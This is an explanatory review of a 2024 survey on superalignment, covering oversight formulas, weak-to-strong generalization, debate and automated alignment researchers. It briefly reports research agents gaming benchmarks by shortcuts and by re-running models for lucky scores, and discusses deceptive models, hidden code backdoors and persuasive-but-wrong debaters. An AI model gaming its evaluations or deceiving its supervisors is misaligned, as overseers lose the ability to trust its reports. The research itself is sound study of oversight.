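# "The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence": Kim and Colleagues' Survey of Superalignment

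## What is the survey, and what does it mean by superalignment?

Superalignment is the problem of aligning AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (2024), by HyunJin Kim, Xiaoyuan Yi and six colleagues, surveys research on this problem. The team came from Microsoft Research Asia, Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, the University of Chicago and Fudan University in Shanghai. They argue that the usual ways of training a model to behave will stop working once the model surpasses the people who judge it. They then review four methods that might help. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human ratings with an AI system's. Sandwiching tests supervision on a model whose ability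 lies between a layperson's and an expert's.

Kim and colleagues posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv on 21 December 2024 and replaced it with new versions on 24 and 25 December. The journal *SuperIntelligence - Robotics - Safety and Alignment* published it in March 2025, in issue 2(1). Six of the original eight authors then joined James Evans of the University of Chicago in writing a position paper, *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which they revised in February 2026. It changes several of the survey's definitions, and the changes help show where the originals were weak. On 17 June 2026, Kim, Ryu and colleagues posted a rewritten fourth version of the survey, which added DongHyun Ryu as an author and regrouped the methods under three headings.

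### Alignment, and where human labels run out

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. The worry is older than language models. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Essence and Prospect*, an earlier alignment survey that shares four authors with Kim's, turn this into a formula. Take two agents, A (the AI) and H (the human), each with a utility function U that gives every action a number for how good it is. A is aligned with H if, whenever H ranks one action above another, A does too. The degree of misalignment is the average mismatch between the two agents' preferences over pairs of actions:

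L = E | [U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)] |

To use this, someone has to find out how H ranks the actions. Current techniques do so by asking people, in one way or another.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and developers train the model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model fine-tuned this way. People pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs the model produced. Developers fit a second model, the reward model R, to those choices by minimizing −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that R learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones. Then they adjust the original model to get high scores from R, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In in-context alignment, the developer steers the finished model through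 its prompt, without further training, by giving it instructions, examples or a request to criticize and revise its own draft.

All of this depends on someone being able to recognize a good answer. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, gives an example of how that fails. A human rater won't know whether a long piece of AI-written code contains a security backdoor, so developers have no rating with which to reward safe code or penalize unsafe code. Aschenbrenner also notes that labellers once cost a few dollars, while people able to write the graduate-level science questions of the GPQA benchmark cost around $100 an hour. He expects that soon even the best experts with plenty of time won't be good enough.

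Consistent mistakes by raters are worse than random ones, which would only add noise. The reward model learns the consistent mistakes, and training then pushes the model towards answers that raters wrongly score highly.

Human labels may still be useful after a model overtakes its labellers, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe this observation as widely accepted and build on it in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Someone who could never have written a proof may still be able to follow it. So supervised fine-tuning, which needs people to write the answers, should fail before RLHF, which only needs people to choose between them. How much longer RLHF lasts depends on the task. Kim and colleagues don't draw this distinction in their account of the limits. They object that accurate and consistent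 feedback gets harder to collect as models grow more complex, that no one can assemble fine-tuning data diverse enough for a superintelligence, and that carefully written prompts can express only a limited amount.

### OpenAI's plan of 2023

The word "superalignment" entered the field through OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). In it, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" They acknowledged that nobody had an answer and that RLHF would not scale to such systems, because people could not reliably supervise them. OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Sutskever, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the problem.

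OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align superintelligence step by step. People would then only ever have to align a system about as capable as themselves, but any error in that first step carries over into every later one. OpenAI listed three technical tasks for aligning the first researcher.

- Develop a training method that scales. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard to judge unaided, and the team would study how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise.
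- Validate the result, by automating the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic internal workings.
- Stress-test the whole pipeline, by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the techniques catch the worst of them.

The company explained in a footnote that, because the timing was uncertain, it chose the harder target of superintelligence over human-level AI. In another footnote, it said that to succeed, it would need a solution along with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

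OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. The word "superalignment" stayed in use, and the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), supplied the first of the four methods that Kim and colleagues review. All four belong to OpenAI's first task, the training signal. The survey has no separate section on the search for problematic internals or the deliberate training of misaligned models.

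### Three kinds of AI, in symbols

Kim and colleagues define types of AI system by comparing their performance with that of humans. A(T) is how well an AI system does on a task T, and H(T) is human-level performance on the same task. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is good at one task, artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at everything, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) far surpasses them at everything. The table shows the survey's formulas beside those of the position paper, in the same notation.

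| | Survey, third version (December 2024) | Position paper (revised February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (ANI) | A(T₀) ≤ H(T₀) on one task T₀, with exceptions such as chess and Go, where A(T₀) > H(T₀); A(T) < H(T) on every other task | A(T₀) ≥ H(T₀) on one task; A(T) < H(T) on every other |
| General (AGI) | A(T) = H(T) on every task | A(T) ≥ H(T) on every task |
| Superintelligent (ASI) | A(T) ≫ H(T) on every task | A(T) ≫ H(T) on every task |

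The entry for narrow AI is awkward. Kim and colleagues first cap narrow AI at human level, A(T₀) ≤ H(T₀), then in the next paragraph make exceptions for chess and Go programs, which have surpassed people. These are the best-known narrow systems, so the cap isn't much use, and the position paper reverses the inequality. Kim and colleagues might have seen the problem in one of their own sources, an IBM explainer on superintelligence in which Mucci and Stryker (2023) wrote that weak AI "excels" at tasks like chess.

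The equals sign in the definition of general AI is also a problem. Any AGI running on a computer would presumably multiply large numbers faster than a person, so its abilities would not equal a human's. By the December formulas, a system that beat people at arithmetic and matched them at everything else would not be narrow, general or superintelligent. Changing "=" to "≥" fixes this.

Large language models are harder to classify, which matters because almost everything in the survey concerns them. A chatbot of late 2024 could translate and write code better than most people but did badly at many other tasks. It therefore fits neither the definition of narrow AI, which requires a system to be worse than humans at every task but one, nor the definition of general AI. The survey is also inconsistent about these models. Its introduction gives language models for healthcare and software engineering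 as examples of narrow AI, but about a page later it describes current language models as significant progress beyond narrow AI.

Kim and colleagues explain the "≫" in their definition as outperforming human intelligence in the quality of results, which is what a plain ">" would mean. They give no threshold, and for some tasks there couldn't be one. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be far better at it, and a definition that literally covers every task rules out superintelligence. A charitable reader will take "all tasks" to mean all tasks with room for improvement. In the position paper, Kim and colleagues call "≫" the core of the definition but admit that they cannot define it for capability, because such a system lies beyond the range of human intelligence. They instead compare capacity, meaning the knowledge and skills a model has internalized,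 which they think is potentially measurable. Superalignment then becomes the job of bringing a model's actual performance up to its superhuman capacity. Most of the difficulty remains, since someone still has to judge performance on tasks that people cannot check, and Kim and colleagues accept that the true measure is unavailable and has to be approximated.

The survey also doesn't specify which human H is. It could be an average adult, a specialist, the best person alive or a whole research institute. Mucci and Stryker had written of thinking skills more advanced than "any human", but the survey's formula drops the word "any". Kim and colleagues restore it in the position paper, where they measure capacity against the supremum over humans, roughly the highest capacity any person has.

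The choice of H matters because it determines when the problem starts. If H is a layperson, a small version of superalignment has existed for years, and Aschenbrenner's rater, looking at code, already faces it. If H is the best team of experts with good tools and a month to work, the problem begins much later. For supervision, the system should be compared, task by task, with whoever is actually checking its work. A system could be far from superintelligent by any of these formulas and still do work that its supervisors can't check. The survey's arguments about human feedback require only that the supervisors can't check the work, so most of them hold despite the loose definitions.

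### A definition from IBM

Kim and colleagues define superalignment with a quotation, "the process of supervising, controlling, and governing artificial superintelligence systems". They first cite two sources for it, one of them OpenAI's announcement, but the announcement doesn't contain the phrase. It comes from Jonker and McGrath's *What is superalignment?*, an explainer for general readers on IBM's website, which the survey cites alone when it repeats the quotation. In the position paper, Kim and colleagues present a longer version of the wording as OpenAI's own statement of the problem, and the phrase still appears in quotation marks in the abstract of the June 2026 revision.

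The citation error hardly matters, but the two formulations differ in substance. OpenAI asked how to ensure an outcome, that systems smarter than people do what people intend. IBM described an activity, supervising, controlling and governing a system, so doing this badly would still count as superalignment. IBM mentions human values and goals only in the next sentence. It also ties the term to superintelligence, which it says does not exist, whereas OpenAI's question applies to any system much smarter than the people in charge of it. OpenAI's target was human intent, which is narrower than human values, since a system that faithfully carries out a criminal's intentions meets it.

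Other papers define superalignment differently. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), a position paper that appeared in the same month as the survey, treats it as the problem of learning at scale from data with unreliable labels when a task is too complex for experts to annotate and the model is stronger than they are. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) adopts OpenAI's question. Of all these definitions, the learning one is the easiest to turn into an experiment, because researchers can already create the condition it describes by deliberately corrupting labels. It is also the least complete, because it leaves out what goals the system should have.

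### Supervision and governance

Kim and colleagues make the borrowed definition more specific by splitting superalignment into two goals, supervision and governance. Supervision means producing guidance signals good enough to keep raising a model's competence after people can no longer supply them. Governance means keeping the model's behaviour harmless and in line with human values. The word "governance" is misleading because the survey uses it for a part of alignment, not for law, regulators or company policy. OpenAI had used it in the ordinary sense, listing "new institutions for governance" as something the world would need in addition to a solution to alignment.

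The supervision goal is the more surprising of the two, especially to readers who think of alignment as restraining capable systems. Kim and colleagues describe superalignment as "increasing the capability and aligning ASI", so a technique that makes a model better at mathematics without human labels counts as progress towards it. One argument for including capability is that improving it and aligning it both require a reliable way to judge work that people can't evaluate themselves. People can't train a model to write better proofs if they can't tell whether a proof is correct, or to leave backdoors out of code if they can't tell whether the code contains one.

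Success at one goal can be mistaken for success at the other. Competence on hard problems is comparatively easy to score, at least where an answer key exists, but a rising score is little evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is checking. Kim and colleagues hold that the two goals must develop together and inform each other. In the position paper, they rename them task competence, which means carrying out instructions, and value conformity, which means behaving as one should. They warn that if only competence grows, the result is a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue aims of its own. The new names are better, at least because "value conformity" won't be mistaken for legislation. But Kim and colleagues also combine both goals into a single utility function, which they assume to be one true standard, beneficial to everyone. People disagree, often sharply, about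 what an AI system ought to do, and better supervision would not by itself settle whose view the standard should encode.

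## How does the survey join separate methods into one program?

Kim and colleagues treat superalignment as the goal and scalable oversight as the way to reach it. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising an AI system on tasks that people cannot check directly or often enough. On this view, most of the survey's methods are different ways to get supervision signals when human labels run out. A weaker model could provide labels, a judge could provide a verdict after hearing a debate, or another AI system could provide preferences.

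The term "scalable oversight" is older than "superalignment". Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of supervising an AI system when parts of its objective are too costly or impractical to evaluate frequently during training. That is mainly a problem of expense, so spot checks help. For example, a developer can pay a doctor to grade one medical answer in a thousand and train a model to predict the grades. Spot checks stop helping when the doctor can't tell good answers from bad ones, which is the situation superalignment is about.

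Kim and colleagues are inconsistent about how scalable oversight relates to superalignment. In the first version of the survey, they described scalable oversight as derived from superalignment. By the third version, four days later, they had reversed the order, which fits the dates of the two ideas. They also call superalignment "a specific case of scalable oversight" shortly before calling scalable oversight a method for achieving it. Both descriptions can be true if scalable oversight is a family of techniques and superalignment is the hardest task they might be used for.

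### A condition for successful oversight

Kim and colleagues write the aim of scalable oversight as an inequality:

E_{X∼D} [ Align(B(A, X, S), O) ] ≥ τ

- A is the AI system, and O is the objective it should follow.
- S = {s₁, …, sₙ} is the set of supervision signals it receives in training, from people or from other AI systems.
- X is an input, such as a user's request, drawn at random from a distribution D.
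- B(A, X, S) is how A behaves on X, given those signals.
- Align is a score for how well that behaviour matches O.
- E takes the average over inputs, and τ is the lowest average that counts as acceptable.

(In the survey A carries a subscript marking it as a narrow AI, although Kim and colleagues go on to discuss it exceeding human ability. Nothing depends on the subscript.)

The inequality is useful because it isolates the signals, S, which Kim and colleagues see as the main difficulty because they have to get better as A nears or passes human ability. But the inequality doesn't include the limits of human judgment, so ordinary RLHF on easy tasks fits it just as well. The hard part is computing the Align score, which requires a reliable way to judge the system's behaviour. Superalignment is a problem because people may not have one. Kim and colleagues don't explain how to measure Align.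 They call τ "predefined" without specifying who defines it, though choosing τ means deciding how much misbehaviour is tolerable, and a developer and a member of the public might choose very differently.

Using an average is also a weakness. Suppose a coding assistant hides a backdoor in one program in every 10,000, and Align gives 1 to a clean program and 0 to a compromised one. The assistant would average 0.9999 and pass almost any threshold, but if it wrote a million programs a day, about a hundred would contain backdoors.

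A stricter condition would limit the bad cases directly, for instance by requiring that the probability of a score below some floor stay under a tiny number δ. This is hard to check. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs roughly three million independent trials without a failure, and must judge every one correctly. Even then, the result holds only for inputs drawn from D. Attackers choose their own inputs, and a model that can recognize a test might behave differently outside it.

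### Twenty-one papers in a grid

The survey's taxonomy divides each method, where applicable, into core concept and analysis, enhancement, evaluation, and application. The table describes the work Kim and colleagues place in each cell.

| Method | Core concept and analysis | Enhancement | Evaluation | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Training a strong model on a weak model's labels; the risk that the strong model deceives its supervisor | Working up through models of intermediate strength; combining several weak supervisors; matching examples to specialist supervisors | None | Reasoning; vision |
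| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a judge; a version that needs little human judgment; weak language models as judges | Training a model to write solutions a verifier can check; training more persuasive debaters | Using debates between models to assess language models | Several copies of a model discuss a problem until they agree |
| RLAIF | Training on a written list of principles; a comparison with supervised fine-tuning; models that reward themselves | Using an AI system's scores directly, with no separate reward model | None | Models that handle images and video; code generation |
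| Sandwiching | The original proposal | None | An experiment with non-experts assisted by a language model | None |

The grid's entries are spread unevenly, with seven each for debate and weak-to-strong generalization, six for RLAIF and two for sandwiching. OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper appears twice, so the 22 entries come from 21 papers. The "evaluation" column mixes research that uses debate to assess language models, in the debate row, with research that tests a way of overseeing a model, in the sandwiching row.

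Kim and colleagues trace the four methods back to three earlier proposals. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person solves a hard task by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and the person repeats the process with the better assistant. Recursive reward modeling applies a similar idea to evaluation. People train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help judge harder ones. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a person and a machine are both rewarded according to the person's goals. Only the person knows those goals, so the machine has to learn them from what the person does.

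Kim and colleagues' claim that weak-to-strong generalization builds on amplification and recursive reward modeling is doubtful. Those two methods strengthen the supervisor. In weak-to-strong generalization, the supervisor can stay as weak as it was, and researchers hope the student will do better than the labels it learns from. In the survey's notation, amplification improves S, while weak-to-strong training relies on A to compensate for a poor S. Other researchers treat weak-to-strong generalization as separate from scalable oversight methods such as amplification. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, introduces it as an option for developers who cannot obtain scalable supervision signals at all. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI's paper on the technique, lists scalable oversight as an alternative way to align a model.

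Combining them makes sense because a student that tolerates bad labels still benefits from better ones. *AI Alignment* reports one such plan from Jan Leike, which is to break a task into small pieces, have people supervise the pieces, and use weak-to-strong techniques to train reward models on their preferences. Sang and colleagues tried a version in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), pooling several weak supervisors and using other AI models to improve the labels. Kim and colleagues report that the experiments covered only yes-or-no classification with models as small as GPT-2, and that the part using debate had limited success.

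### Where the grouping doesn't fit

Unlike the other three methods, sandwiching is an experimental design. Researchers pick a model that is better than non-experts at some task but worse than experts, ask the non-experts to supervise it using an oversight technique, and have experts grade the result. The technique could be debate, AI feedback, or anything else a non-expert can use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a technique's effect by how far alignment under non-expert supervision falls short of alignment under expert supervision. In the inequality, the non-experts and their technique supply S, and the experts measure Align.

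Kim and colleagues define sandwiching as a technique for evaluation. Their formulas for it include a separate symbol, SO, for the oversight strategy being tested, which the experts' grades help to revise. Yet they list sandwiching beside debate and RLAIF as another approach to scalable oversight. The list could lead a reader to ask whether sandwiching works better than debate, when sandwiching is a way to test strategies such as debate.

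One of the two RLAIF applications in the taxonomy trains small code-writing models on feedback from larger ones. This is practical, but it requires a stronger model to supervise a weaker one, so it can't be used to train the world's most capable model.

Governance is one of the survey's two stated goals, but it gets no methods of its own. Perhaps Kim and colleagues assume that training signals good enough to teach competence can also teach harmlessness, since O can include both. Some entries do concern values. The written principles in the RLAIF row are meant to make a model harmless, and one weak-to-strong study measures deception. But in their introduction, Kim and colleagues also worry about the intentions of human supervisors. None of the four methods addresses this concern, and a better training signal makes a malicious supervisor more dangerous.

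### Three paradigms and a new definition

In their later position paper, *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (2025), Kim, Yi and colleagues sort the same research by who or what produces the signal.

- Sandwiching now covers people supervising with the help of AI. It takes in debate with a human judge, recursive amplification, and consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer.
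- Self-enhancement covers AI systems that improve their own outputs with little human input. AI feedback belongs here, and so does debate without a human judge.
- Weak-to-strong generalization still means training on a weaker model's labels.

The abstract of the June 2026 revision of the survey names the same three paradigms.

The new scheme is better because it separates two methods that the old debate row grouped together, a contest before a human judge and a discussion among copies of one model. The two have little in common as sources of supervision. The new scheme also puts sandwiching alongside the other paradigms, but only by changing what the word means. In the older sense, which *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* still used in February 2026, sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. A superhuman model has no such experts, so the word is an odd choice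 for a way of supervising one, and "assisted human oversight" would have been clearer.

Some methods still fit more than one category. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a strong model's work, on the theory that criticizing is easier than labelling or judging. The strong model then uses the criticism to act as its own teacher, guiding its training word by word. The strong model improved on both reasoning and alignment benchmarks. The method belongs under two headings because the criticism comes from a weaker model and the detailed training signal comes from the strong model itself.

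Kim and colleagues also put the position paper's definition of superalignment, bringing a model's capability (its performance in practice) up to its capacity, into symbols. In simplified notation, let C(A) be the capacity of system A and U(A) the value of what it actually does, judged for both competence and conformity to values. The definition concerns systems for which

C(A) ≫ sup_H C(H),

where sup_H C(H) is roughly the highest capacity of any human. Superalignment then means making C(A) − U(A) as small as possible.

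Suppose a model has learned enough statistics to spot an error that invalidates a drug trial, but its human raters never noticed such errors and rewarded it for praising the trial. Its capacity is high, but its capability on this task is low. Better supervision would get the model to use what it already knows. The new definition therefore excludes making a model more knowledgeable, which the survey's phrase "increasing the capability" included. Because U includes values, a model that uses its full capacity to deceive people doesn't count as perfectly aligned. The subtraction also requires measuring capacity and performance on the same scale, and nobody has yet built one for superhuman systems.

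### Attacker, learner and critic

Minlie Huang and four colleagues combine the methods differently in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, the December 2024 position paper that defines superalignment as learning from noisy labels. They propose a loop of three models. An attacker writes queries designed to make a learner fail, the learner answers, and a critic explains in words what is wrong with the answer. The learner then trains on the criticism. People step in for a small share of cases. All three models can be versions of the same underlying model.

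Huang and colleagues assign roles rather than sorting methods as Kim and colleagues do. One of these roles, the attacker, has no counterpart in the survey's taxonomy. It looks for rare failures that an average hides. As evidence that this can work, Huang and colleagues cite AutoDetect, in which three cooperating agents found weaknesses in leading chatbots with a success rate above 30%. They acknowledge that the full loop is conceptual and would be very hard to run smoothly in general, though they think it is feasible for mathematics and code. They also report evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs become less varied.

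If the attacker, learner and critic all come from one model, they may share its blind spots, so that the attacker doesn't probe for errors the critic can't detect. Combining the survey's methods raises the same worry, because a weak supervisor, an AI rater and a debate judge built from similar models could all approve the same bad answer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) asks whether alignment strategies fail independently or together.

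### What the survey leaves out of OpenAI's plan

The survey's taxonomy omits interpretability (examining a model's internal workings), tests on deliberately misaligned models, and the automated alignment researcher at the centre of OpenAI's 2023 plan. Huang and colleagues at least list the search for "problematic internals" and automatic adversarial tests as parts of evaluation, but none of their three modules involves examining a model's internal workings.

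Because the survey leaves out the automated researcher, the other methods have to achieve much more. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI's researchers say their technique is meant to align only the first model able to automate machine learning and alignment research. Kim and colleagues discuss the same technique as a route to aligning superintelligence, with no automated researcher to take over the alignment work partway.

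By 2026 Anthropic had tested parts of OpenAI's idea. In April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem of training a 4-billion-parameter model using only the labels of a 0.5-billion-parameter one. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as when trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

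The winning method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another strong one failed on code. When the team tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics data, for example, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one, which let them score well without using the weak teacher.

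A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. The evaluator rejected methods that measurably damaged general ability, and kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

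For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check on general ability was also loose, and would generally have missed drops smaller than 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by around ten points in half of them. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents re-running the same model to get a higher score by chance.

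The experiment closest to OpenAI's plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This was a weaker model aligning a stronger one, as OpenAI had hoped, but the two were very close in ability.

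In both studies, someone had already built a working stand-in for Align, either benchmarks or an automated audit, and the agents only had to raise the score. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly for that reason. Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of an experiment on a "model organism", a model built to show some flaw so that researchers can study it. Someone has to judge how relevant that experiment is to whether a different system, the next AI agent, is scheming. A mistake in that judgment could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Most oversight methods split the research into subtasks, but this helps only if people can judge the subtasks more easily than the whole, and experts will disagree about some of them.

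## How do the four methods work, and what have experiments shown?

### Weak-to-strong generalization

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, introduced performance gap recovered (PGR), the measure on which Anthropic's agents reached 0.97. The paper's procedure has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Have the supervisor label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
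3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could have done.

PGR is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image-classification experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 vision network that classified 56.6% of test images correctly. A classifier built on a stronger vision model scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and the classifier's ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%. A second, weaker student scored only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8%. A less accurate classifier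 can have a higher PGR because PGR is measured against each student's own ceiling.

In Kim and colleagues' formulation, the supervisor minimizes its average error against the true labels, and the student minimizes its average error against the supervisor's labels. Under that objective, the student does best by copying every mistake the supervisor makes, which would give a PGR of zero. The method works only if the student doesn't imitate the supervisor perfectly. OpenAI's researchers hope that it won't, because pretraining has already taught a large model most of what it needs for the task, and the weak labels only have to show it which task to do.

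The survey's formulas have the supervisor label the same examples it trained on, which appears to be a slip. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* split each language dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Examples that shared a question were kept in the same half. A model that has just trained on correct answers tends to repeat them. Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of new questions right but 95% of its training questions. Under the survey's formula, the student would learn from labels that are 95% correct, but its score would be compared with the supervisor's 60%, so almost any student would look impressive. Kim and colleagues probably wrote down the wrong set, since they criticize a vision study for a similar overlap between the weak and strong models' training data.

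OpenAI's main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. The reward-model result is the most worrying for alignment, because RLHF relies on the reward model to represent human judgment.

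The researchers got the biggest improvement on the language tasks by adding a term to the student's objective. The term trains the student towards its own best guess, which lets it disagree confidently with the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Their version assumes that about half the answers are "yes", so it doesn't carry over easily to open-ended writing.

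Kim and colleagues don't mention this term in their summary of the paper, but they do discuss bootstrapping, in which a weak model labels data for a slightly stronger one, which then labels new data for a stronger one still. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bootstrapping through two intermediate models helped on chess, where small gaps between supervisor and student were much easier to cross than large ones. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse at chess than the same model with no fine-tuning.

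The researchers acknowledge that two features of these experiments probably make the method look better than it is. The students' pretraining text contained plenty of human-level answers to similar questions, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to read. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's. The AlexNet experiment avoids the first problem because its students had never seen labelled images in pretraining. The 2026 result of 0.97 is far above OpenAI's typical results, but it came from small models.

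### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss. Kim and colleagues express this as a minimax problem, in which each debater chooses the strategy that does best against the strongest possible reply.

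The payoff in this formula is the judge's verdict, so it rewards the more persuasive debater, whether or not that debater is right. Whether it also rewards honesty depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope well-trained debaters will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The survey presents this outcome as a property of the game rather than a hope.

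A counting problem from the same paper shows how a lie can become hard to defend. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million (there are 78,498). Alice must also say how many of them are below 500,000. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime without counting all the primes below a million.

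In theory, a debate between perfect debaters would let a judge who can make only quick checks settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real debaters have limited computing power.

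Their one experiment with machines used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. In those games, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the judge always had some facts to rely on.

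### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, but a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

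| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging because training a debater to win amounts to training it to persuade. But the quotations may have helped the judges more than the arguments did. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that judges in one of Khan's tests did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

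Kenton and colleagues ran a broader test on nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models as judges. Every judge did best when it could read the source article. When the judge had no article, how debate compared with letting the judge answer directly depended on the judge and the type of question, as the table shows. Kim and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they report that debate was less effective than direct answering, with or without the article.

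| Judge | Debate against answering alone, when only the debaters have the article | Debate against answering alone, when there is no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The difference also wasn't significant on questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, but it helped only a little or not at all when they were just better at reasoning. The second case is relevant to superhuman systems, whose advantage would lie partly in their reasoning.

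Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often found the flaw in the other side's argument. So even if a lie is easy to refute, refuting it may not be enough to convince the judge. Three rounds of debate were also no better than one, which is a poor sign for a theory that depends on debaters answering each other's replies.

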